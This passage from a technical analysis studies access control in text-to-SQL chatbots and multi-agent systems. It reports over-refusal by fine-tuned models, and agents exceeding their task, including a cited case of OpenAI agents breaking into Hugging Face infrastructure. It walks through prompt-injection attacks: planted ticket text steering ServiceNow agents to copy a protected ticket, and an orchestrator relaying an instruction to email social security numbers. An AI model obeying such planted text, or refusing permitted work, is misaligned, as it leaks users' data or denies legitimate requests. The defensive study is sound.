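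GPT-5-mini also guessed the names of forbidden columns that the prompt no longer mentioned, and the number of its queries naming a real one rose from 69 to 144. Column names are often predictable, and a model given a staff table without a salary column may well write "salary" anyway. Hiding a column from the model doesn't protect it if the application's connection can still read it.

Worked examples did little here too. On LiveSQLBench, they improved one model slightly, made another worse and left GPT-5-mini about the same. Training on Spider had a larger effect. Llama3-SQLCoder's violations on that collection fell from 50% of questions to 6%, but its over-refusals rose from zero to 20% of all questions, or well over a third of the permitted ones. The second trained model, Qwen2.5-14B, also remained quick to refuse on the unfamiliar collections, and its share of correct, compliant answers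 to permitted LiveSQLBench questions fell from about 11% to 3.5%. Fei and Yang conclude that the models had learned to refuse more often rather than to apply a policy.

A more recent experiment suggests that models have improved but still make errors. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, ran the Spider and BIRD cases on four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Prompted directly, these models broke the policy on 6.4% to 8.9% of BIRD questions, about the same as the best models in the earlier study. Small models improved much more. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had broken the policy on 66% of BIRD questions, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B did so on 12.6%. Su and colleagues reduced this to 5.65% by training the model on its own successful attempts and placing it inside a program that checks every table and column a query refers to. They acknowledge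 that some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more readily.

In both of the main studies, ordinary code produced the answer key and applied the policy the same way every time. A deployed application could run the same code on each query the model writes, much as LangShield did on the job site. Fei and Yang accept this and say that enforcement should stay in the database. They wanted to know whether a model can recognise a forbidden request early enough to give the user a sensible refusal instead of a database error. That is a reasonable goal, and models that miss 5% or 10% of cases can still be useful for it as long as the database also enforces the rule.

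### A salary column worked by hand

Klisura and colleagues print an example in which a role could see employees' names but not their salaries, and the one-step model wrote a query for average salaries anyway. A rule of this kind looks simple. Suppose that a company lets its analysts read the staff table except for the salary column, and writes the rule in PostgreSQL like this:

```
GRANT SELECT (name, department, grade)
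ON staff TO analyst
```

An analyst asks the chatbot to list everyone, best paid first. The model writes:

```
SELECT name FROM staff ORDER BY salary DESC
```

The result contains only names, so a model or a program that checks the columns in the result would find nothing wrong. But the order of the names reveals who earns more than whom. An analyst who knows what two colleagues earn also learns that everybody listed between them has a salary in that range. *Rank-Based Inference over Web Databases* (2014) developed attacks of this kind on websites that rank their results, and showed that the ranking can reveal private attributes the site never displays.

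Filters reveal even more, although no salary ever appears in a result. The analyst can ask whether Eva is among the people who earn over 50,000, then over 75,000 or 25,000 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven questions narrow a salary between 0 and 100,000 to a band of less than 1,000.

PostgreSQL would block both of these if the connection ran under the analyst role, because it requires read permission on every column a query uses, including those used only for sorting or filtering. Fei and Yang's labelling program also counts these columns. If the chatbot connects under a role with broader access, the model has to check for them itself.

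A join can reveal salaries without using the salary column at all. Suppose that the company keeps a table of pay scales, which lists the annual pay for each grade, and that analysts may read it:

```
SELECT staff.name, pay_scales.annual_pay
FROM staff JOIN pay_scales
ON staff.grade = pay_scales.grade
```

The database runs this query even under the analyst role, because the role is allowed to read every column the query uses. If everyone is paid according to grade, the result is a complete list of salaries. Fei and Yang give a similar example, in which a role that isn't allowed to see salaries can calculate them by multiplying the hourly wage by the hours worked. They leave such cases out of their study because the usual access rules don't cover them.

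A view is a stored query that other queries can use as if it were a table. Suppose the finance department has a view named staff_costs, which shows each person's name and cost, calculated as salary plus 20% for taxes and pensions. By default, PostgreSQL reads the tables behind a view with the rights of the view's owner. Analysts who are allowed to read the view can divide each cost by 1.2 to get the salary. Their query names only the view, so a checker that reads the query without looking up the view's definition will not find the salary column.

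For the sort order, a database rule works better than a model's judgement because it applies every time. The join and the view are harder for the database, which compares names with grants and cannot detect that annual pay and salary mean the same thing. A model could in principle recognise this and refuse. Neither study tested whether models do, because both labelled questions by the tables and columns in the query, and would have counted the join with the pay scales as permitted.

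### Working out one salary from two averages

A company may want analysts to see average salaries but not individual ones. A column grant can't express this rule, since calculating an average also requires the right to read the column. The developer would have to provide the averages through a view or function, or else tell the model to enforce the rule.

Five people work in the design department. An analyst asks for their average salary and learns that it is 52,000. He then asks for the average without Eva, perhaps because she is the manager, and learns that it is 50,000. The rest is arithmetic:

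- The five salaries add up to 5 × 52,000 = 260,000.
- The four without Eva's add up to 4 × 50,000 = 200,000.
- Eva therefore earns 260,000 − 200,000 = 60,000.

Each question follows the rule and would be harmless on its own. The analyst doesn't even need to choose the groups. If the company publishes only one average per department and Eva joined in June, the averages for May and June give him the same two numbers.

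Database researchers call this problem inference and have worked on it for decades. The oldest remedy is to set a minimum group size, so that the system refuses to average fewer than, say, four salaries. Both of the analyst's questions meet that minimum. Raising it doesn't help much, because he can ask for the average salary of all 200 employees and then of the 199 other than Eva.

The system could also refuse a question about a group that overlaps too much with the group in an earlier question. But several groups with smaller overlaps can still reveal one person's salary. For example, three people, A, B and C, form three pairs, and any two pairs share only one person. Adding the total pay of A and B to that of A and C, then subtracting that of B and C, gives twice A's salary. The same method works if A, B and C are departments, and further subtractions can then isolate one person.

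A more thorough remedy keeps track of what each user could already have worked out. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) describes a system that models a user's beliefs about the secret data as probabilities. The security policy limits how certain the user may become, and the system checks each query against that limit before the database runs it. In the example, it would answer the first question about the design department and refuse the second.

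This needs a separate database account for every user, which the paper assumes but most web applications don't have. The system must also make assumptions about what the user already knew. If Eva's four colleagues have told the analyst what they earn, the first average alone reveals her salary. Two analysts who each ask one question and compare the answers could also defeat a system that tracks them separately.

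Another kind of protection is noise, a small random error that the system adds to each answer so that subtracting one from another no longer gives an exact result. Suppose that each average is off by about 1,000. To estimate Eva's salary, the analyst multiplies the first average by five and the second by four. This multiplies the errors too, so his estimate is typically off by about 6,400. The averages remain useful, and her salary is fairly well hidden.

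But if the system draws a new error each time, he can ask each question 100 times and average the answers, which reduces his error to about 640. Differential privacy, the formal version of this method, therefore sets a budget for how much all the answers together may reveal. Once users have used it up, the system has to stop answering or add much more noise. In small departments, the noise needed may obscure the average. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also object in *SAFENLIDB* that noise makes text-to-SQL results less accurate, which matters to someone who has asked for an exact figure.

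Liu and colleagues instead had a model spot such series. They tested it on 540 conversations, some harmless and some in which a series of innocent-looking questions together revealed protected data. Unlike the two access-control studies, this test represented users with bad intentions. The model received the rule and the earlier questions, and had to decide whether the next answer would reveal too much. GPT-4o judged 79% of all conversations correctly, but only half of those that relied on aggregates such as averages. A small Llama model trained for the task judged 80% of the aggregate conversations correctly, but it approved only 84% of the harmless conversations, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. A model that judges by the conversation so far has the same weakness as separate accounting for each analyst, because a user can start a new conversation or have a colleague ask the next question.

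Chatbots probably make these series of questions easier to ask, since the analyst no longer has to write SQL, but the evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues showed that a language model can plan such a series by using one to write their attacking conversations, but they didn't compare it with people working unaided. In *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities* (2024), a second language model helped an attacker reconstruct a hidden database schema from the queries that a text-to-SQL system produced. It did not recover the values stored in the database. Even before these chatbots, an attacker with some technical skill could get help from a program, because *QuerySnout* (2022) automated the search for series of queries that reveal a private fact about one person.

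## Rights gained through chains of tools and agents

The analyst who worked out Eva's salary combined the two averages himself. In an application with several agents, each a language model with its own tools, permitted steps can add up to a leak that no authorised user asked for. One agent reads a record it needs for its job. A second looks up another record and copies the contents to a place where an outsider can see them. Each step passes its own access check.

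### Two agents and a help-desk ticket

ServiceNow sells help desk software, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security tools for such platforms, described an attack by a user who could file tickets but could not read other users' tickets.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises incident tickets to categorise them. The other can read, create and update records in any table derived from ServiceNow's general table of tasks. He then used a low-privileged account to file a ticket that instructed any agent reading it to copy the description of another specified ticket into this one before finishing its job. The instructions allowed an agent that couldn't do this to look for one that could.

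The attack began when the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket:

1. The first agent read the description, including the planted instructions. Its own job was only to read and summarise.
2. ServiceNow's software searched for an agent that could do the rest and found the second one.
3. The second agent read the other ticket, which the attacker could not open.
4. It wrote the contents into the attacker's ticket.
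5. The attacker opened his own ticket and read them.

The stolen text ended up in the attacker's own ticket, as in the Supabase demonstration. Supabase's assistant used the service role, but Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who started the conversation, so ServiceNow's access rules applied throughout. Those rules allowed every step because an administrator may read one ticket and edit another.

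ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on during the test. Costello also used more elaborate text to get an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and he could email data out where the system allowed it. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

Three default settings made the attack possible. The available language models supported "agent discovery", which lets one agent find another. Agents in the same channel joined the same team automatically, and each newly published agent was visible to the rest of its team. Costello believes most administrators don't know about the components that do this.

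He reported the behaviour to ServiceNow, which replied that it was intended and clarified its documentation. In an interview for AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, he added that the company had emailed its customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. This account of the reply comes from Costello, whose employer sells a product that monitors for such attacks. ServiceNow's own *Role masking for AI agents* confirms that an agent without further restrictions inherits all the roles of the user who triggered it.

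ServiceNow treated another of Costello's findings, a flaw that let someone without an account impersonate a user, as an ordinary bug. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026) dates the fix to 30 October 2025. In the ticket case, by contrast, the company had no faulty line of code to correct.

Costello recommends that a person approve each call to a tool that changes records or sends email. He also recommends small teams of agents, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text cannot reach one that can edit records. Separate teams would have stopped the ticket attack.

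Role masking would probably not have stopped the attack. With role masking, an administrator lists the roles an agent may use, and the agent runs with only the listed roles that the user also holds. This could keep an agent from handing out the administrator role. But the record-editing agent has to read and edit tickets to be useful, so its list would normally include the roles the attack needed. ServiceNow also lets companies restrict who may start an agent, but here an administrator had started the agent.

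### Requests that lose their limits on the way

Naik and colleagues built their system around a similar division of labour. The SQL agent could read their personnel database and a notification agent could send email, but neither could do both. An orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among others, passed requests to the two agents, which had no information about each other.

Text planted in a department name made the SQL agent fetch the social security numbers and return them with an instruction to email them to the attacker. The orchestrator had requested only an answer to the user's question, but it treated the instruction as the next step and passed it to the notification agent. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

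An agent that receives such a request is unlikely to question it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, and one agent's message reaches the next as a prompt.

A request can also lose its restrictions as agents pass it along. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The orchestrator forwards the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment service accepts the order because the finance agent has a valid credential, which identifies the caller but doesn't show that the order came from an email.

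*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every agent's authority be cryptographically traceable to a grant by a human. In the invoice case, this would help if the grant recorded that the user had allowed only reading. To prevent the ticket attack, the grant would have to record the task as well as the administrator's identity, because the administrator had every right that the agents used.

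### Escalation measured against the task

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, build their definition on the task. For a user's request *q*, they call the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it *T_q*. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action outside that set:

```
action ∉ T_q
```

An action can be a tool call, including its arguments, or a message to another agent. Copying a second ticket counts as escalation because the administrator's request didn't require it, even though the administrator is allowed to copy tickets.

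This definition and a check on the user's rights each catch cases that the other misses. If a clerk asks a chatbot for everyone's salary, his request requires the salary query, so the query falls inside *T_q* even if he has no right to see the data. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the same request to illustrate a definition based on rights, in which an agent becomes a confused deputy when it reaches a resource that the user is not allowed to access. A database application needs to test both whether the request requires a query and whether the user has a right to the data.

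Nobody can list *T_q* in advance for every possible request, and Ji and colleagues treat it as known only to an imaginary oracle. Their defence therefore approximates it with general rules about which sequences of steps look dangerous. It rests on three assumptions about trust:

- The tools come from a trusted supplier, although their results may contain an attacker's text.
- Agents don't exceed their task unless hostile input prompts them to.
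- The agent in a single-agent system is trustworthy, but a system with several may include a third party's agent with malicious instructions built in.

The second assumption now looks optimistic. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of the harm that agents can do through unintended actions.

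Ji and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the system's design and tools but can't alter the models or their actions directly. That leaves five routes:

1. A malicious user types instructions into a request.
2. A tool returns a result that contains instructions.
3. The system retrieves a document with planted instructions from a collection that it searches for background material.
4. One agent sends instructions to another that has tools the first one lacks.
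5. An unverified agent misuses its own tools.

### Two ways to open a front door

Ji and colleagues' single-agent example is a smart home where guests can leave messages and only the owner may grant access to the front door. The owner asks the assistant to let in her daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. They ran this on CaMeL, a system that fixes the sequence of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added a sentence giving his own ID as the guest's, and CaMeL granted him access.

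The attacker changed only a value, so the plan ran as intended. A database application has the same problem if an agent takes a customer number from a note and passes it to a parameterised query. The note can determine whose record the query updates, even though it cannot change the query's structure.

The multi-agent example uses AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which each agent's messages go to all the others. A user installs a third-party web browser that comes with a search agent. Hidden instructions tell this agent to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The search agent has no tool for unlocking doors, but the house also has a trusted agent that controls the locks. When the user runs a search, the lock agent receives the search agent's request and unlocks the door.

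The attack also worked when the search agent was benign and the instruction came from retrieved content. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the attacks on two other frameworks, but reported no success rates.

### Labels, paths and rules

Their defence, SEAgent, is a form of mandatory access control, in which a system enforces centrally set rules whatever its programs try to do. It works outside the agents and checks each tool call before the call runs.

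First, someone labels the components. Each tool gets five labels:

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What it acts on | Local resources, external services, physical devices |
| What it does | Read, write, execute |
| How much harm it could do | Low, moderate, high |
| Whether its results are private | General, personal |
| Whether its results are safe to read | Trusted, unfiltered |

Agents get only the trusted or unfiltered label, and document collections get that and the privacy label.

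Next, SEAgent builds a graph of each request as it runs. The user, the agents, the tool calls and the document collections are points on the graph. An arrow joins two points whenever one passes a message or result to the other. In the smart home, the arrows lead from the user to the search agent, then to the lock agent, and then to the unlocking tool that the lock agent is trying to call.

SEAgent compares this path with its rules. The one that applies here reads:

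```
Goal  deny
Path  agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule  A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND B.sensitivity!="LOW"
```

The middle line describes a path from an agent to a tool with something in between, and the last line sets conditions on the labels of that agent and tool. The search agent is unfiltered and unlocking a door is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user. It does this however the message to the lock agent is worded, because the rule doesn't examine the message.

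A rule can also prompt the user for approval, and the user can allow the same path permanently. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

SEAgent starts each request with a new graph, so a web search in the morning doesn't block an unrelated task in the afternoon. Because an attacker could plant an instruction that takes effect during the next request, SEAgent also clears the agents' memory each time. A separate language model picks out the earlier results that the new request needs, and SEAgent puts each one back on the graph with its source attached.

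### What the tests found

Ji and colleagues tested four rules on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two collections of attacks on agents. They compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded, given as a range where a collection has several categories.

| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
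|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: harmful action | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: theft of data | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: planted documents | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: all attacks | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |

IsolateGPT did worst when planted documents reached the model that makes its plans.

SEAgent's results of zero are plausible because a fixed rule stops every path that matches it, however persuasive the attacker's text. But they depend on how well the rules fit the tests. All the data thefts in InjecAgent end with an email, and one of the four rules blocks private data from reaching the email tool. That rule would not have matched in the ServiceNow or Supabase demonstrations, where the data went into a ticket. The agent-to-agent attacks had no large test collection, so the only evidence that SEAgent blocks them is the front-door case.

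Ji and colleagues also tested SEAgent on ordinary tasks from API-Bank, which need one or more tools. With the memory component switched off, SEAgent did slightly better than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three, but scored 71% against the unprotected agent's 79% on tasks with two. It took about as long as the unprotected agent and raised two false alarms. In both cases, the agent had read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could label Wikipedia as trusted, which is questionable because anyone can edit the site.

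With the memory component on, the average success rate fell from 73% to 68%. The paper calls this drop modest, but success on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%. SEAgent also used about a third more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and a task that had taken under two seconds took three to six.

SEAgent was more efficient in longer conversations among several agents, where it used 32% fewer tokens for planning trips and 39% fewer for arranging mortgages while meeting at least as many of the users' goals. This saving came from the shorter memory. The simulated tools weren't detailed enough to label, so Ji and colleagues applied no access rules, and the results don't show how many legitimate tasks the rules would have blocked. The rule check took 3 to 6 milliseconds.

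### What the rule writer has to get right

A language model can do much of the labelling. A model's labels for InjecAgent's 80 tools agreed closely with people's overall, but less well on sensitivity. The model gave a tool for opening web pages a low rating, while people chose moderate because the page might be a phishing site. Since the rules ignore tools with a low rating, this mistake could let an attack through.

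The rule against instructions in tool results applies only if the first tool is both external and unfiltered. Someone might reasonably label a company's ticket database as local because the company runs it, but the rule would then not apply to text that customers had written there.

A tool that runs any SQL is even harder to label, because each tool has only one set of labels. The same tool may read a public price list, a customer's complaint or a table of passwords, and may also delete them. If it carries labels for the worst case, SEAgent will block an agent's second query whenever the first has returned anything, even harmless data. If it carries milder labels, planted text can direct the second query. The rule writer could match patterns in the SQL, but attackers could evade these as they evaded the lists of forbidden words. Narrow tools, each for one kind of query, would be easier to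 label.

Ji and colleagues say that the asterisk covers indirect routes, but their printed algorithm compares a rule only with paths of the same length. If the software follows it exactly, the front-door rule covers one intermediary, and a request relayed through two would need another rule. One printed rule also uses the label "integrality", but the rule language defines only "integrity". In a live system, such a slip could disable a rule without anyone noticing, because calls that match no rule go ahead.

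A correct rule can block useful work. Under the rule against instructions in tool results, SEAgent would stop the attacker from changing the guest's ID, but it would also block a genuine request from the daughter, because both requests follow the same path from an untrusted message to a sensitive tool.

Gregory and colleagues studied the general form of this problem, called label creep. Once an agent has handled sensitive data, a cautious system labels everything the agent produces afterwards as sensitive. They simulated thousands of tasks without a language model and counted the tool calls that were labelled sensitive. There were fewer when agents were connected directly, or when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. Sending every message through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points when four of a task's 20 tool calls were sensitive. No arrangement eliminated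 the problem, so they argue that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

*SafeFlow* (2026) uses a language model to work out what each step did, then applies fixed rules to make the final decision. This could distinguish harmless steps from harmful ones more precisely, but in tests it added an average of 8.8 seconds and 3.7 model calls to each harmful workflow.

### Functions that lend rights on purpose

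Databases have had a deliberate way to lend rights for decades. In PostgreSQL, the developer marks a function SECURITY DEFINER to make it run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's. This suits the company that wants its analysts to see average salaries but not individual ones:

```
CREATE FUNCTION average_salary(dept text)
RETURNS numeric
LANGUAGE sql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = hr, pg_temp
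AS $$
  SELECT avg(salary) FROM staff
  WHERE department = dept
$$
```

The function's owner may read the salary column, but the analysts may not. An analyst who calls the function uses the owner's right for one calculation and gets back one number, the average salary for a department he chooses. He can't exclude Eva from that average, but he could still estimate her salary by comparing the averages from before and after she joined.

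Developers have to write such functions carefully and let only the intended roles call them. The search_path line matters because PostgreSQL looks up unqualified names in a list of schemas that the caller can change. Without that line, if the function called a helper function without naming its schema, an attacker might get PostgreSQL to run the attacker's own helper with the owner's rights. A function that concatenates its argument into a query is open to SQL injection, and the injected SQL also runs with the owner's rights.

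ServiceNow offers a similar choice for its agents. *Define security controls for an AI agent* explains that an agent can run as the "dynamic user", who is whoever invoked it, or as an "AI user", a separate account whose roles may grant more rights than the invoking user has. Like a SECURITY DEFINER function, an AI user can give the invoking user extra rights, but it restricts their use far less precisely. The developer of average_salary decided in advance what the function would do with those rights. An agent running as an AI user has all of that account's roles throughout its task, and a model decides how to use them after reading text that an attacker may have written.

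Which setting is safer depends on the attack. If a low-privileged user types a malicious request, running the agent as the dynamic user is safer, because the agent can do no more than that user can. If an administrator opens a record with planted instructions, an agent running under a separate account with few roles would do less damage than one running as the administrator.

PostgreSQL functions run with the caller's rights by default, which creates a risk much like the one in the ticket attack. If an administrator calls a function that someone else wrote, that person's code runs with the administrator's rights. Administrators can guard against this by limiting who may create functions and by checking a function's code before calling it. A help desk can't limit who writes tickets in the same way, because its users need to file them.

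## What the cases share with SQL injection and where they differ

In each of the attacks on chatbots, assistants and agents, the attacker gained access to data or operations through rights that belonged to a program or another person, as happens in SQL injection. But the attackers used six different methods, and parameterised queries, which completely protect the login form, would not fully prevent any of them.

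### Six patterns

| Pattern | Where the input enters | Rights used | Nearest classical counterpart | Would a parameterised query repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open request through an over-privileged connection | The chat box | The application's database role | A web page that runs any SQL a visitor types | No. The request determines the whole query |
| A claimed identity | The chat box | The application's role, as if for another user | A customer number changed in a web request | Not alone. The program must also take the ID from the login |
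| Stored text acting with the reader's rights | A record that somebody else opens | The reader's, or a service role's | Second-order SQL injection; stored cross-site scripting | No. The text affects what the model writes |
| A defeated read-only guard | SQL that the model passes on, or another tool argument | The connection role's right to write | SQL injection with stacked queries | Partly. It protects values and rules out a second statement, but harmful functions still run |
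| A misjudged or inferable rule | An ordinary question | The connection role's right to read | A missing permission check; inference from statistics | No. The query is well formed and harmless in structure |
| Delegation | A record or message that one agent reads | A second agent's, or those of the user who started the first | The confused deputy | No. Each agent's query may be correct |

The first two patterns came from the job site, where a visitor deleted the users table by asking, and user 1 got another user's email address by claiming to be user 2. A support ticket made Supabase's assistant copy API keys to a place where a customer could read them. A COMMIT followed by a deletion got past the read-only transaction in Anthropic's reference server. Models told to enforce access rules answered some forbidden questions with no attacker involved. An analyst could work out Eva's salary from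 two permitted averages. On ServiceNow, one agent passed a planted request to another, which copied a ticket the attacker could not open.

An attack can combine patterns. The ServiceNow attack began with stored text and ended with delegation. Text planted for the AWS Labs server could reach it through an authorised user and then get past its list of forbidden words.

Only two rows list SQL injection as the nearest counterpart. Most of the others list older failures of access control, which parameterised queries were never meant to fix. This partly explains why people disagree about whether the comparison is useful.

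### Commands, values and the next token

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison dangerous because of how each system handles commands. A database engine carries out instructions, but it only stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries enforce this difference. He says the fixes for cross-site scripting and for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, enforce this difference too.

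Unlike SQL, a language model has no separation between commands and data to restore. It predicts each token from a single sequence that includes the developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's job description. All of these influence the prediction, and no part of the model is reserved for commands.

David C mentions three lines of research aimed at reducing the problem: detecting injected text, training models to prioritise instructions over data, and marking data so that the model can recognise it. He regards all three as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't make one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Developers should therefore reduce its likelihood and impact, and if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

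This argument about guarantees is convincing, but it doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed. A model that predicts tokens can still learn to ignore most planted instructions, as some newer models did in the tests by Naik and colleagues. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" no full remedy will appear.

His argument also covers only some of the six patterns. It applies best to claimed identities, stored text and delegation, where the model gives somebody's words an authority they lack. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still delete a table for a visitor if its developer had told it to turn every request into SQL. It would also calculate the two averages that reveal Eva's salary. In these cases the model follows its legitimate instructions, and the fault lies in what the application lets it do.

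### A definition that needs an intended query

The first formal definition of SQL injection makes the difference more precise. It comes from Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, which they presented in January 2006. They describe a web application as a function that builds a query by joining pieces of text:

```
q = c1 + f1(i1) + c2 + f2(i2) + ...
```

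Each *c* is fixed text that the developer wrote. Each *i* is an input from the user, and each *f* is a filter that may change the input, for example by escaping its quotation marks.

The database's grammar turns the finished query into a parse tree, whose branches divide the query into conditions, comparisons and values. The developer decides which kinds of node the user may supply. An input has a valid syntactic form if one node of a permitted kind has exactly that input beneath it, with nothing missing or added. The query is an injection attack if it meets two conditions:

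1. The whole query has a valid parse tree, so the database would accept it.
2. At least one filtered input within it does not have a valid syntactic form.

Su and Wassermann's example is a shop page that lists a customer's stored card numbers for one type of card. The page escapes quotation marks, but the card type is a number and has no quotation marks around it. A customer named John chooses type 2, and the 2 sits under a single node for a number. An attacker enters a 2 followed by the word OR and a condition that is always true. SQL groups AND more tightly than OR, so the tree for the query's conditions becomes this, with braces around the attacker's input:

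```
OR
  AND
    uname = 'John'
    cardtype = {2
  a condition that is always true}
```

The input begins inside one branch and ends in another, so no single node contains it exactly. The definition therefore classifies it as an attack, which is correct because the database would return every card number in the table.

The definition relies on the developer's fixed text to show what the query was supposed to do. Su and Wassermann acknowledge that if a developer mistakenly writes a query that drops a needed table, it does not count as an attack. They also assume that a web application is not meant to be "an interface for arbitrary interaction with the database", which is close to what a text-to-SQL application is.

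Suppose that the language model is treated as the filter *f*. It takes a question and returns an entire query, and the developer's program adds no fixed SQL:

```
q = f(i)
```

The filtered input is now the whole query, so the node above it is a complete statement. If the developer permits users to supply statements, no single statement counts as an attack; otherwise, every query does, including Alice's search for jobs in London. Permitting only SELECT statements would separate reads from writes, but not permitted reads from forbidden ones.

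Stored text makes the definition even harder to apply. In the formula, each piece of the query comes from the developer or from one input. But when a model has read Alice's question and a stranger's job description, any word of its next query may depend on both.

Su and Wassermann encountered a milder form of the problem in Bugzilla, a bug tracker that let users save search conditions. A condition that was always true was not an attack in this case, because it only made the search return more bug reports. They therefore let developers permit whole conditions as input. A text-to-SQL application extends that permission to the entire query.

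Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, published in 2012, object that a change of syntactic structure is the wrong test even for ordinary applications. They give examples of errors in both directions:

- Suppose that a page puts a PIN straight into a condition, and an attacker enters a call to a database function instead. The call sits neatly under one node, so the definition can accept it. The developer could forbid function calls as input, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that developers would know everything they need to forbid.
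- Suppose that a program joins a file name and an extension with a dot to make one text value. Neither input is a complete value, so the definition reports an attack although the user has done nothing wrong.

Their own test is whether any part of the input ends up outside a finished value, such as a number or a piece of text. A function call does, and a file name doesn't. The test classifies both examples correctly, but it doesn't make the comparison hold for text-to-SQL.

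The attacker on the job site asked to change another user's phone number. The only words copied from his request into the SQL could have been values (a name and a number), and the model supplied the UPDATE command. Nobody injected any code if only copied words count as input. But if input includes everything the model writes because of the question, the SELECT in Alice's query is injected code too.

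Neither definition can separate an attack from ordinary use, because the deciding fact lies outside the query. Consider this one:

```
SELECT email FROM users WHERE user_id = 2
```

A query for user 2's data is normal when user 2 asks for it, but is horizontal privilege escalation when user 1 does. The parse tree is identical in both cases, so only the record of who logged in can distinguish them. The application therefore has to check whether the user is allowed to have the result, whereas with SQL injection it has to check whether the input altered the query.

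Checking the user's rights would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the administrator had every right that the agents used. A check would also have had to consider what she had asked for.

### Where the comparison holds

The two are still worth comparing because the login form and the job site's chatbot share a design fault. In both, a program joins trusted and untrusted text in one string and relies on another component to tell them apart. The forged form exploited that fault much as a quotation mark does in SQL injection, and the planted job descriptions exploited it much as a stored username does.

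The standard description of the weakness is broad enough to cover both. GCVE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes a product that builds "all or part of an SQL command" from outside input without neutralising elements that could modify the intended command. A text-to-SQL application builds all of the command from outside input, but the word "intended" causes the same difficulty as before, because the developer had no particular query in mind.

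Several flaws in the read-only servers fit even the strict definition of SQL injection. Anthropic's reference server sent fixed text before the model's SQL to open a read-only transaction, and fixed text after it to roll the transaction back. If we treat the three messages as one string, the developer meant the model's part to be a single statement. A COMMIT followed by a deletion is two statements, so it doesn't fit under a single permitted node. Su and Wassermann's test would have rejected it, and the patched server also permits only one statement.

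The Apache Doris server, which put an unchecked database name in front of a query, is an even clearer example. So is the link that inserted SQL into Supabase's dashboard, an attack that involved no language model. A programmer can find and correct the faulty line in each.

Other guard failures are less clear cases. A single SELECT that calls a harmful function has a valid form, the gap that Ray and Ligatti identified in the definition. The developer based the policy on a mistaken view of what a SELECT can do, and joining strings more carefully would not have helped.

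The comparison can therefore be dangerous or useful, depending on how a developer applies it. A developer who looks for a prompt equivalent of the parameterised query probably won't find one, and may trust a product that claims to provide it. But the comparison is accurate for the code between the model and the database, and a developer who ignored it would miss flaws that have well-known fixes.

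### Repeatability

SQL injection is usually repeatable. If the code and the data stay the same, the same input produces the same query, and the database parses it the same way. A tester can demonstrate the flaw once, fix it, and send the same input again to confirm that the attack no longer works.

The same text may work on a language model one time and fail the next, as the falsified answer on the job site did with the agent.

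A low success rate is less reassuring when the attack text sits in a record, because every question that retrieves the record is another attempt. Suppose that each attempt has a one in 500 chance and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 questions is:

```
1 - (499/500)^500 = 0.63
```

After 1,500 questions, it is 95%. The attacker doesn't need to do anything during that time.

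Low success rates also make testing harder. If a tester sees no successes in 500 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to the texts the tester tried, and an attacker can write others.

Attacks on read-only guards lie between the two. The model may not always pass on the attacker's SQL, but once the SQL reaches the guard, the outcome is as predictable as in any SQL injection. A developer can therefore test the guard by sending it queries directly.

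### Skill and knowledge of the schema

An attacker who injects SQL through a web form needs to know some SQL and have some idea of where the original query places his input. He often also needs the names of tables and columns, which he may have to infer from error messages or small differences in the page. Automated tools can do much of this work, which reduces the skill required.

In text-to-SQL, the model writes the SQL and already has the schema. An employee who would never attempt SQL injection might, out of curiosity, claim to be a colleague.

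Planting text often takes more preparation, because the attacker may never see the model's replies and may have to guess table names or the format of an agent's notes. Attackers can practise on their own copies of open-source frameworks, so this is hardest with private systems.

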